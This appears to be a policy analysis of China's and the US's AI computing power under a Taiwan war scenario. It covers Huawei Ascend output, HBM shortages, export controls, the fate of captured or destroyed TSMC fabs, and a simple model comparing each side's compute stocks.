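That bottleneck is HBM. Manufacturers make it by thinning ordinary memory dies, stacking them and connecting the layers with thousands of tiny vertical wires. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, has long made ordinary memory but is new to HBM. Huawei has had to design its chips around the memory it can find. One version of its Ascend 950, the 950PR, appears to use ordinary low-power memory, while Huawei saves its scarce HBM for another, the 950DT.

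Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows how much of that production depends on foreign memory. The last column gives computing power, calculated from the unit counts using Epoch's and ChinaTalk's conversion rates.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
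| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

So more than 40% of Huawei's output still needs foreign HBM, and chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 14%. Even 14% may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei developed its memory with CXMT, so CXMT may be the supplier.

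Advanced packaging is also in short supply. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists it, along with advanced processors and HBM, among the technologies China has severely limited access to. But China has packaged chips for the world for decades and can still import many of the machines it needs. Packaging would probably become the main problem only if Chinese companies got much more HBM.

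### What a Chinese chip can do

China is further behind the United States in AI computing power than its number of chips suggests. Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by CSIS, estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. Of the Chinese chips, 1.9 million were H20s or similar cut-down models, and most of the rest were also slower than America's best.

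Counting chips also understates Nvidia's lead in production. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million, a ratio of about four to one. Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's output would be 23 million and Huawei's 880,000, a ratio of 26 to one. Adding the other Chinese designers would bring China's total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Performance depends on more than arithmetic speed. The Ascend 950DT moves data to and from memory about as fast as an H100, which matters when a model is generating text. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, and plans to put 8,192 in a single group. Huawei's weak point is its software. Epoch reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not finish a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. 880,000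 H100-equivalents from Huawei are therefore probably less useful for training than the same amount from Nvidia. That disadvantage should shrink as Chinese developers get more practice with Huawei's chips.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Huawei plans to release a new AI chip every year. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the Ascend 960 would go on sale in 2027. Huawei has since said that one version will be ready in the first quarter of that year, nine months early. The company promises to double performance with each generation through the Ascend 970 in 2028. SMIC's next process will be only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package.

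Forecasts of Chinese output vary widely. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would produce 4 million chips in 2027, and called its assumptions very aggressive. Even so, it found that Huawei would have 2% of Nvidia's total computing power that year, down from 5% in 2025, because Nvidia was growing faster. Epoch based its forecast on memory supply and estimated that Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, if it used only Chinese HBM. SemiAnalysis considered processors alone and thought that China could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC gave Huawei all its advanced capacity.

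These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because SemiAnalysis counted dies that could be made and Epoch counted finished chips that would have Chinese HBM. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* recounts a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend line. A 910C contains two dies, so someone who mistook dies for chips would double the forecast. Epoch's later figure of 1.5 million chips is higher partly because half are 950PRs, which need no HBM.

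The range is wider still by 2030. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Chinese companies would by then start 18 times as many HBM wafers a month as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a year, which is more than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026 but less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. The scenario depends on several companies expanding quickly and on Chinese HBM improving, so it is better treated as a peacetime upper limit than as a likely outcome.

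Huawei's biggest technical gamble, stacking two layers of processor circuits to make up for SMIC's coarser printing, would help only after that. Huawei calls the method LogicFolding and has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Its first AI chip to use the method is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to stack much denser circuits.

### Can China build an independent supply?

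Chinese state media present the past year as proof that it can. In the *Global Times* article *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, Ma (2026) cites Huawei's faster schedule and CXMT's mass production of a new generation of memory. But CXMT's new products are ordinary memory for phones and similar devices, a type of memory China could already make. They matter for chips like the 950PR but don't solve the HBM problem.

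A better argument for Chinese independence is that volume can make up for weak technology. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a strategy in which SMIC doubles its wafer production and designers join smaller dies with advanced packaging, which could produce large volumes at reasonable yields without EUV machines. Huawei is already using smaller dies and building its own fabs, and Tom's Hardware reports that those fabs could exceed the current output of SMIC's comparable lines. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports also give Huawei a large home market, even though Chinese companies are short of compute.

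China has made less progress on memory and lithography. SemiAnalysis predicted that China could be making HBM3E, the type of memory Nvidia used in Blackwell, by 2026, and Wccftech concluded from this that the bottleneck would be short-lived. Late in 2026, Chinese HBM is still not available in volume. CSIS described reports that Huawei was testing an EUV machine and hoped to make 5-nanometre chips with it in 2026. Epoch now expects Chinese EUV machines only after 2030, and it expects Huawei to use processes that do not need them through 2028.

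Export controls have slowed China a great deal, mainly by denying it EUV machines and HBM. They have also given Chinese companies a reason to buy from one another and to improve Chinese versions of tools they would otherwise have imported. By 2029, China will probably be making several times as much AI computing power at home as it does now. But it is using foreign equipment to expand, so this growth would not make it independent in a war.

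Bonding machines join layers of chips and are important for LogicFolding. Epoch notes that the main suppliers are European and that export controls do not cover most of their products. Besi, a Dutch supplier, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% earlier that year. Chinese toolmakers are trying to catch up. Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026, and Huawei has set up a toolmaking company called SiCarrier. For now, a Chinese plant that uses no American chips can still depend on Dutch, Japanese and American machines.

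### What war would change

Chinese developers would probably lose rented computing first. American companies own or supply many of the data centres they use abroad, and Washington could order those companies to end the service. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers could lose access to about 1 million H100-equivalents within days. An American order would cause this loss even if Taiwan's fabs were still working. A few hosts might refuse, but they would struggle to get replacement parts.

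Legal sales would end too. Smuggling would shrink because there would be few new Nvidia chips to steal or divert, and American buyers would pay very high prices for those. Smuggled Korean HBM would also be harder to get, especially if South Korea joined in sanctions. Some smuggling would continue because prices in China would be high, but it would probably involve older chips from data centres in countries that stayed neutral.

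Chinese fabs would keep running at first, even after ASML withdrew its engineers. Chinese companies have had years under export controls to stockpile spare parts, but lithography machines need regular servicing, and some of their parts have no Chinese substitute. Fabs also use up chemicals continuously, including light-sensitive resists that come mostly from Japan. China has an advantage in a few other materials, such as germanium. In August 2026 it was delaying shipments of germanium products to Taiwan, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Nobody outside SMIC knows how long the company's stocks of parts and chemicals would last. Yields would probably fall before production stopped, as engineers serviced machines less often and took parts from some to repair others.

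To offset these losses, the government could direct all of SMIC's advanced capacity to AI, most likely at the expense of phone chips. This would do little for AI chips that need HBM, because memory already limits their number, but it could greatly increase production of chips like the 950PR, which use ordinary memory. A year's supply of 950PRs needs about 96 million gigabytes. If a wafer of ordinary memory holds 1,600 gigabytes, that would take only 60,000 wafers, or less than 2% of CXMT's likely annual output. China could therefore make several times as many of these chips before it ran short of memory. However, they would suit only some AI work. The 950PR processes a user's request well but is slow at generating the reply, which requires constant reading from memory.

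The change would also take time. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC. If the government reassigned SMIC's production lines in January, the extra chips would start to appear in September. The same delay would reduce the early effects of a cut-off, because wafers already in production could be finished over the following months.

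A rough range for a war beginning in January 2027 combines these effects. It assumes that nobody attacks Chinese fabs and that China gets nothing from captured fabs in Taiwan. The estimate starts from China's supply of new chips in 2026, about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, excluding rented computing. Chinese designers supplied 1.1 million of these, and the rest were imported or smuggled.

In the low case, shortages of parts and materials cut domestic production by about half, and Chinese HBM remains scarce. China gets about 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, or 30% of its 2026 supply. It gets no more than that in the third year because the capacity lost as machines wear out offsets any new capacity.

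The high case begins with 900,000 H100-equivalents from planned production with Chinese memory. Redirected phone capacity adds 400,000 late in the year, and the H200s in Hong Kong add 600,000 if the reported number is right, for a total of 1.9 million, slightly more than in 2026. By the third year, the Hong Kong chips no longer add to supply, but Chinese toolmakers have kept the fabs running and HBM production has grown, so annual supply could reach about 3 million, nearly twice the 2026 level. The largest uncertainty is how well SMIC and CXMT could run their plants without foreign help, which they have never had to do.

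## Could China make AI chips in fabs it captured?

Captured Taiwanese fabs would run short of foreign parts and servicing, as China's own plants would, and the newest lines would suffer most. Those lines print chips with EUV machines, which no plant in mainland China uses in production. If China invaded and foreign suppliers cut it off, it would probably make very few AI chips in Taiwan during the first year. But if it won control of TSMC without a war and the suppliers stayed, it could direct more new computing power than Huawei could produce in any year of this decade.

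Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States might go from "two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind". McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan*, quotes this warning and rejects it, calling the plants "a hollow prize". McCallion also quotes a Chinese economist who argued that if the West imposed Russia-style sanctions on China, "we must seize TSMC". But the same sanctions would also cut off the captured fabs.

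### Buildings, power and staff

The plants would first have to survive the war. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan’s Semiconductors are Irrelevant* predicts that the water supply would fail, that Chinese forces would attack the electricity system, and that the damage to roads, bridges and tunnels would last for years. Taiwan's economics ministry sounds more confident. In July 2026 it dismissed a warning from Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). But an energy system that can handle delayed gas shipments may still fail if it is bombed.

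Electricity is probably the easiest of these problems for Beijing to fix. Once the fighting stopped, China would control the sea routes and could ship in fuel. Xinhua's *Mainland willing to provide Taiwan with reliable energy supplies after reunification* (2026) reports that Beijing has already promised this, though only for a peaceful takeover.

Staff are harder to replace. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, and they note that its most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them. Most employees would still be on the island and need an income, and an occupying government could order them back to work. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) doubt that such pressure would be enough, because forcing people to do a job well is much harder than stopping them from doing something. They also point out that many Taiwanese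 executives are American citizens or have children who are, and would hesitate to work for a company that Beijing controlled.

A little arithmetic shows why half-hearted work matters so much in a fab. Suppose a wafer goes through 1,000 steps, and each step succeeds with probability *p*:

*share of good wafers = p^1,000*

If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each step works 99.99% of the time, about 90% of wafers are usable, but if each step works 99.9% of the time, only 37% are. Real fabs catch and redo some mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the loss. Still, inexperienced or resentful staff could cut output severely even if no one refused to work.

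### Foreign machines and materials

An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular servicing and updates from ASML, according to TechCentral, a South African news site. ASML depends on two German companies, TRUMPF for the light source and Zeiss for the optics. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) adds that TSMC also needs American design software and Japanese chemicals. It argues that this network of suppliers protects Taiwan, and that an invasion might be worthwhile if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made much the same point in 2022 when he said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". Liu had an obvious interest in discouraging an invasion, but TSMC does depend on these foreign suppliers.

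It is unclear how long a captured fab could run without them, because nobody has tried. Older lines would keep running longest, since SMIC's engineers already use similar machines. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process, for instance, does not need EUV. But Nvidia's current processors come from newer processes that do, so China would have the most trouble running the lines it most wanted. Processes older than 7 nanometres are of little use for AI, and they brought in only about a quarter of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025, according to figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*.

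### Designs and memory

China could keep making an existing Nvidia processor in a captured TSMC fab without Nvidia's consent, as long as the production line still worked. A fab prints each layer of a chip from a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and TSMC holds the masks for the chips it is making.

Chinese designs would take longer, because engineers would have to adapt them to TSMC's processes. Vision of Humanity lists limited access to design software among China's problems, but Washington lifted its restrictions on that software in July 2025, so Chinese companies could have fairly recent versions when a war began. Huawei has a head start on the older lines because TSMC has already made millions of Huawei processors.

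Memory would be a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts only three producers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), none of them Chinese, and a shortage of HBM already limits Huawei's production. Capturing TSMC's plants would give China excellent processors and packaging lines, but it would not end that shortage. The same paper finds no alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at comparable scale or yield. Micron's memory plants in Taiwan might help, though they too need foreign machines and materials.

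With better processors, China would get more computing power from its scarce memory. Nvidia's 2026 chips average nearly four H100-equivalents each, compared with about 0.8 for Huawei's Ascend 910C, and both typically carry eight stacks of HBM. But Nvidia's processors need newer memory than Chinese companies can make in volume, so China would mostly depend on the stacks it found in Taiwan.

### What China might get in the first year

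China could use any finished chips it captured without running a fab. If two weeks' worth of Nvidia's packaged chips and finished servers were still on the island when Chinese troops arrived, they would amount to about 900,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Huawei will make all year. China would probably capture far less, perhaps 100,000 to 200,000, because owners would rush to fly their stock out and fighting would destroy some of the rest. Destroying the fabs would not stop China from capturing them, because many would be in warehouses and server factories.

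Under a full embargo, China might make between zero and about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the captured plants in the first year. The upper figure equals about five days of Nvidia's current output. It assumes that power returns quickly, that enough staff cooperate to finish some of the half-made wafers, and that the packaging plants still have HBM in stock. After most invasions, output would probably be closer to zero.

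The equipment in captured fabs could be worth more to China than any chips made there. Taiwan's fabs contain many of the same kinds of tools that SMIC uses, along with stocks of spare parts and chemicals. In a war SMIC would lose its foreign suppliers, so captured equipment could keep Chinese plants running longer. Some of this equipment belongs to other Taiwanese chipmakers, such as United Microelectronics, and would survive if only TSMC's plants were destroyed.

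### What China might learn over five or ten years

China already learns from TSMC without capturing its fabs. *Star Hostage* (Brazil and Brazil, 2026) traces staff moving between TSMC's operations in China and several Chinese companies under sanctions. Taiwanese prosecutors have also accused a former TSMC manager of copying 21 confidential documents and trying to pass chip secrets to China, according to *Экс-менеджера TSMC обвинили в попытке передать Китаю секреты чипов* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

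Capturing the fabs would give China far more to learn from. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026) reports that Taiwan's government intends to keep TSMC's most advanced technology on the island despite the company's expansion in Arizona. The newest processes and most of the people who understand them would therefore be within China's reach.

Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, compare TSMC's engineers with the more than 1,600 German rocket specialists whom the United States brought over after the Second World War in Operation Paperclip. The US Army estimated that the Germans had advanced its rocket programmes by ten years. The comparison probably overstates what China would gain. The Germans joined a country that could build or buy everything their rockets needed, whereas much of the TSMC engineers' expertise is in getting good yields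 from EUV machines. That expertise is of little use at SMIC until China has such machines.

Other skills would transfer sooner, especially in packaging and in finding the causes of defects. SMIC developed its own 7-nanometre process under Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director, so even one well-placed engineer can matter. Chinese toolmakers could also study captured EUV machines. Taking one apart might speed up work on a Chinese version, but Chinese companies would still have to learn to make mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

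All this might advance Chinese chipmaking by a few years over the following decade, though that is little more than a guess. Destroying the fabs would prevent only part of that gain, because the engineers would still be in Taiwan, out of work while mainland companies were hiring.

### A takeover that left TSMC working

China would gain the most if the fabs never stopped running. In Collins and Erickson's 2023 scenario, the Chinese military begins live-fire exercises all around Taiwan in May 2027. Shippers and their insurers stay away, food and fuel run low, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. In August, a Chinese state chip fund and SMIC offer to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing promises to protect all traffic to the island if Taiwan accepts. The machines, staff and supply contracts stay in place.

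If foreign governments then cut off a Chinese-owned TSMC, Nvidia, Apple and TSMC's other customers would lose their chip supply too. In their 2024 paper, Collins and Erickson call this an "economic murder-suicide pact" and think that American allies and powerful interests inside the United States might refuse. Their main precedent is Russian oil, on which Washington avoided serious sanctions for more than a year after the invasion of Ukraine because it feared the costs at home. They argue that TSMC matters several times more to the world economy than Russia's oil sector does.

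Beijing could keep selling chips to American customers while reserving some of the best for Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. If Chinese companies took a tenth of what TSMC now makes for Nvidia, they would get 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year, about twice what all Chinese chip designers supply in 2026.

Collins and Erickson consider the scenario unlikely, and they suggest several defences. Taiwan's government could hold a "golden share", which would let it veto any sale of control. American investors own 41% of the TSMC shares that trade in Taipei, and US authorities could try to cancel sales that China had forced. Taiwan has resisted Chinese purchases before. When the Chinese company Tsinghua Unigroup tried to buy stakes in three Taiwanese packaging and testing firms in 2015, a long security review led to the end of all three deals. These measures might stop a purchase that Taiwan's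 government opposed, but they would do much less if that government had decided to give in. According to RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, the United States generally has no good responses to either a peaceful or a contested unification unless it has already invested in capacity elsewhere.

Some Chinese commentators also want to keep TSMC whole. In August 2026 湖畔看局, a Beijing social media account on Taiwan affairs, proposed three guarantees for the company after unification, according to 蕃新聞. TSMC would keep its autonomy and its ability to build up technology, it would gain closer access to the mainland market, and smaller firms and ordinary Taiwanese would share in the benefits. The account traced TSMC's success to long research and global cooperation, and its author understands that TSMC is worth far more as a working company than as occupied property.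 But the proposal is not evidence of a government plan, and many TSMC employees would remember what became of Hong Kong's promised autonomy. The guarantees also would not replace ASML's service engineers.

### Could Washington simply withhold support?

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States can keep China from inheriting TSMC without destroying its plants, by barring American companies from supporting them. Citing Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, the Council names three such companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines deposit thin layers of material or find tiny defects. Without their help, China could not maintain the existing equipment, much less keep up with competitors.

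According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan's National Security Bureau also sees no need to destroy the fabs. Chen Ming-tong, then the bureau's head, compared TSMC to a golden hen that would lay no golden eggs for China.

The Council adds that talk of destroying the plants hurts Taiwan even if nobody acts on it. In March 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, accused Washington of secretly planning "the destruction of Taiwan", and the Council fears that such stories weaken the will to resist. Another advantage of withholding support is that Washington could restore it if China withdrew.

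The argument is strong for the EUV lines but weaker for the first months after capture. A machine that nobody can repair may still run until it breaks, and an embargo does not affect the tools and parts China already has.

It also depends on several governments keeping up an embargo, perhaps for years. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt they would last. They note that Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Thailand did not join the sanctions on Russia, which was an easier target than China. That comparison is a little too pessimistic for chipmaking, because none of those countries makes lithography machines. The countries that matter most, including the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, did join. Pham and Scholten worry about them because American tariff threats have strained relations with Europe and Beijing has been courting European leaders.

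China's dependence on foreign technology is also shrinking. John Lee and Jan-Peter Kleinhans wrote in The Diplomat in 2020 that Beijing was unlikely to risk its access to that technology for a gamble that would bring "only short-term advantages" at best. Export controls have since removed much of that access, so China has less to lose, and an embargo will do less harm as Chinese toolmakers improve. The Council's case is therefore stronger for a war in 2027 than for one in 2035.

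### What Taiwan could credibly do

Yadav and Reason compared four ways Taiwan might protect its chip industry or keep it from China. They relied on published sources and argument and did not model a war, so their conclusions are judgements about how credible each option is.

| Option | Yadav and Reason's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the fabs | Little credibility | Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons, and Taiwan would wreck its own economy and morale |
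| Disable selected equipment | More credible, as a last resort | Taiwan could avoid losing the plants permanently |
| Evacuate key staff | Unlikely | Taiwan would have to pick the right people and hold out long enough to move them |
| Rely on sanctions and foreign help | Sanctions likely but hard to keep up | The costs would divide the countries that imposed them |

They add that if Washington advised Taiwan to destroy its fabs, Taiwan might conclude that American forces were not coming. That is a good reason to doubt that the threat would deter Beijing. But the fabs could still be destroyed even if Beijing did not believe the threat, and the effect on computing power depends on what happens to them. The comparison also assumes that Taiwan would make the decision, which Colby disputes.

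### When destruction would take chips away from China

Destroying the plants would deny China nothing if the fighting had already ruined them, or if the staff had fled and the suppliers had gone for good. If the embargo held, destroying the newest lines would deny China very little, at most a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents in the first year. In that case the more important loss for China might be the tools and spare parts that could have kept SMIC running.

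The loss would be much larger if China held intact fabs and the embargo then failed. Suppliers might gradually return after a year or two, or Beijing might trade chip exports for parts and servicing. After 2030, Chinese companies might also learn to maintain the machines themselves. In these cases, destroying the fabs could deprive China of millions of H100-equivalents a year. But American leaders would probably have to decide during the invasion whether to destroy them, before knowing whether the embargo would last.

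A negotiated takeover could give China just as many chips, but destroying the fabs would be hardest to justify in that case. They would probably still be supplying American companies, and there might be no war in which to destroy them.

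## Who would lose more computing power, and for how long?

US-aligned developers would lose more. Three years after Taiwan's plants stopped, they might have a little over a fifth of the computing power they would otherwise have had, while Chinese developers might have about half. US-aligned developers would still have roughly eight times as much as Chinese developers, because they start with so much more. To overtake them, China would need either many years of fast growth at home or working plants in Taiwan.

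### The claim that the West would lose more

Hendrycks and colleagues make the best-known case that an invasion would hurt Western AI more than Chinese AI. It takes up only a few paragraphs of *Superintelligence Strategy*, in a passage on why countries should make their own AI chips. The argument runs as follows:

- The world has only one source of high-end AI chips, which is Taiwan.
- Many analysts think the chance that China will invade in the next decade is at least 10%.
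- An invasion would cut the West off from new AI chips.
- China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the United States set aside in the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that provided about $50 billion. It could therefore withstand the shock better.
- An invasion would thus damage Western AI "much more than it would damage China's". It could even reverse the West's lead in chips and give China a decisive advantage in AI.

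Taiwan does have a near-monopoly, and American plants could replace only a small part of its output in the first years. The point about Chinese spending is weaker, because after years of such spending, Huawei's output of computing power is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

The conclusion also contains two separate claims, that the West would lose more computing power and that China could end up ahead. A country can lose far more than its rival and still be far ahead, so the second claim follows from the first only if China's supply would outgrow America's before the chips already in American data centres stopped mattering. Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss those chips. They also do not say whether the plants would be in ruins or making chips for China, which makes a large difference to the result.

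For the wider economy, however, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, so it includes the chips in cars, phones and factory machines. China makes many of those goods. The finding supports the old idea that losing TSMC would cripple Chinese industry, but it is weak evidence about AI computing power, because the United States buys more of that than China does.

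### The reply

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* doubts that China would gain computing power relative to the United States, because China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute. In a war the United States would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smugglers, and it would still have TSMC's Arizona plant and whatever Intel could make. The writer concedes that a war would probably disrupt Chinese chipmaking less, since Chinese production would be hard to stop without bombing the fabs, but is "pretty uncertain" about the balance and asks for someone to model it.

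China's existing stock of AI chips shows more dependence on Taiwan than its new purchases do. By ChinaTalk's count, foreign chips provided about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese developers in early 2026, but only about a third of the computing power China is adding this year. Epoch AI found that Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. China would therefore lose less new supply in a 2027 war than it would have in a 2024 war.

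The post mentions America's larger stock of chips only in a footnote, which suggests that the stock might give the United States an advantage if each side disabled the other's fabs and nobody was making chips. This point deserves more weight, because the stock would help American developers even if Chinese fabs kept running, until those fabs made up the difference.

### A simple model of stock and supply

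How long China's stock of AI chips would take to overtake the American one depends on the size of each stock and on how many chips each side adds and retires every year. Three measures describe what a war would do to the two stocks. A side's loss against its own prospects is how much less computing power it has than it would have had if the plants had kept selling chips. The compute ratio compares the two stocks, and the overtaking date is when China's becomes the larger one.

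An example with invented numbers, which ignores retirements, shows how far these measures can diverge. The United States starts with 100 units of compute and China with 20. While Taiwan's plants trade with everyone, the United States gets 60 new units a year and China gets 10. Without Taiwan, the United States gets 5 and China 6. If China captures working fabs, they give it 14 more units a year. After three years the stocks are:

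| Taiwan's fabs | United States | China | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trading | 280 | 50 | 5.6 |
| Destroyed | 115 | 38 | 3.0 |
| Captured and working for China | 115 | 80 | 1.4 |

If the fabs were destroyed, the United States would have 59% less computing power than it otherwise would, and China would have 24% less. Hendrycks and colleagues are right on that measure, but the reply is also right because the United States would still have three times as much computing power as China.

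If yearly supply stays constant, China needs 80 years to catch up with the United States after the fabs are destroyed, because it starts 80 units of computing power behind and gains only one unit a year. If China captures the fabs instead, it gains 15 units a year and overtakes the United States in the sixth year.

The result is very different if supply grows. Suppose the fabs are destroyed and China's supply doubles every year, from 6 units to 12 to 24. The table shows the stocks at the end of each year if American supply stays at 5 units and if it also doubles.

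| Year | China, supply doubling | US, supply flat | US, supply doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | 38 | 110 | 115 |
| 3 | 62 | 115 | 135 |
| 4 | 110 | 120 | 175 |
| 5 | 206 | 125 | 255 |
| 6 | 398 | 130 | 415 |
| 7 | 782 | 135 | 735 |

China overtakes the United States in year five if American supply stays flat and in year seven if both countries' supplies double every year. In the second case, China catches up because its supply starts one unit larger and that surplus doubles too. The surpluses add up to 63 units after six years, which is less than the 80-unit gap, and to 127 after seven.

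If American supply had started at 6 units or more and also doubled, China would never have caught up. The side with the smaller stock narrows the gap in units only while it adds more each year than its rival. When it adds less, the gap grows, even if the ratio between the two stocks falls.

### How much each side has

The real stocks of computing power are less certain than the invented ones, partly because researchers count different things. Epoch AI used customs records and data on Chinese production to work out where chips end up. It found that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. The method is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese news report on the findings, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The American share rose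 to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are slower on average.

Counting by owner gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, even if a Chinese developer is using it, and leaves out smuggled chips. An earlier count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the American share at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, but it covered only 500 large systems. In all of these estimates, the United States has most of the world's AI computing power and China is a distant second.

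Converting shares into amounts requires an estimate of the world's stock of computing power. ChinaTalk, using Epoch's data, puts it at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the stock will reach about 52 million by the end of 2026, an increase of 32 million over the year.

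Sales figures suggest this estimate is about right. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which leaves 9 million for all other companies. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*.

ChinaTalk's estimate included about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on Chinese soil in early 2026. China will have bought, smuggled or made another 1.6 million during the year, for a total of about 3.5 million at the end of 2026. That is 7% of the world total. Epoch's figure is 10%, but it is an average that includes earlier years, when China could buy more American chips. If China still has 10% at the end of 2026, its stock will be 5.2 million.

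A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals half as many.

The other figure comes from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), in which the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. Assuming the 1.5 gigawatts includes that overhead, it corresponds to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if all the chips are H100s, or 1.9 million if they are all newer Blackwells. Both totals are well above Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025. At the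 top of Epoch's range, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's compute. China's stock could therefore easily be a million H100-equivalents larger than 3.5 million, but it is probably not several times larger.

Most of the remaining 48 million belong to US-aligned developers and cloud companies. If a few million are in countries that would side with neither power, the US-aligned group has about 45 million, or 13 times as many as China.

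In peacetime, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power depends on whether the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, count as Chinese. If they do, the ratio is about 10, and it would rise to 13 if Washington ended the rentals when war began. The opening days of a war would therefore probably increase America's lead, before the loss of Taiwan's fabs had any effect.

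### Three years without Taiwan

US-aligned developers received about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If a war began in January 2027, they would therefore still receive an estimated 1.5 to 7.5 million in the first year and 3 to 15 million in the third. The table combines the low and high ends of these ranges with the low and high estimates for China. It sets second-year supply halfway between the first and third years, ignores retirements, counts rented chips with their owners, and assumes that captured fabs give China nothing. The middle case uses the midpoint of each side's range.

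| Situation at the end of 2029 | US-aligned stock (millions) | Chinese stock (millions) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants kept trading, supply grew 60% a year | 293 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| Plants stopped, best case for the United States | 79 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Plants stopped, middle case | 65 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Plants stopped, worst case for the United States | 52 | 10.9 | 4.8 |

In the middle case, US-aligned developers have 78% less computing power than they would have had otherwise, and Chinese developers have 53% less. Counting the computing power that Chinese developers rent would raise China's loss to about two-thirds, if those rentals would otherwise have grown in step with the American stock. The United States and its allies lose more in every version.

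At the end of 2029, US-aligned developers would have as much computing power as they had expected to have in June 2027, putting them about two and a half years behind schedule. Chinese developers would be about a year and a half behind. Each side's delay would keep growing until its yearly supply returned to the planned level.

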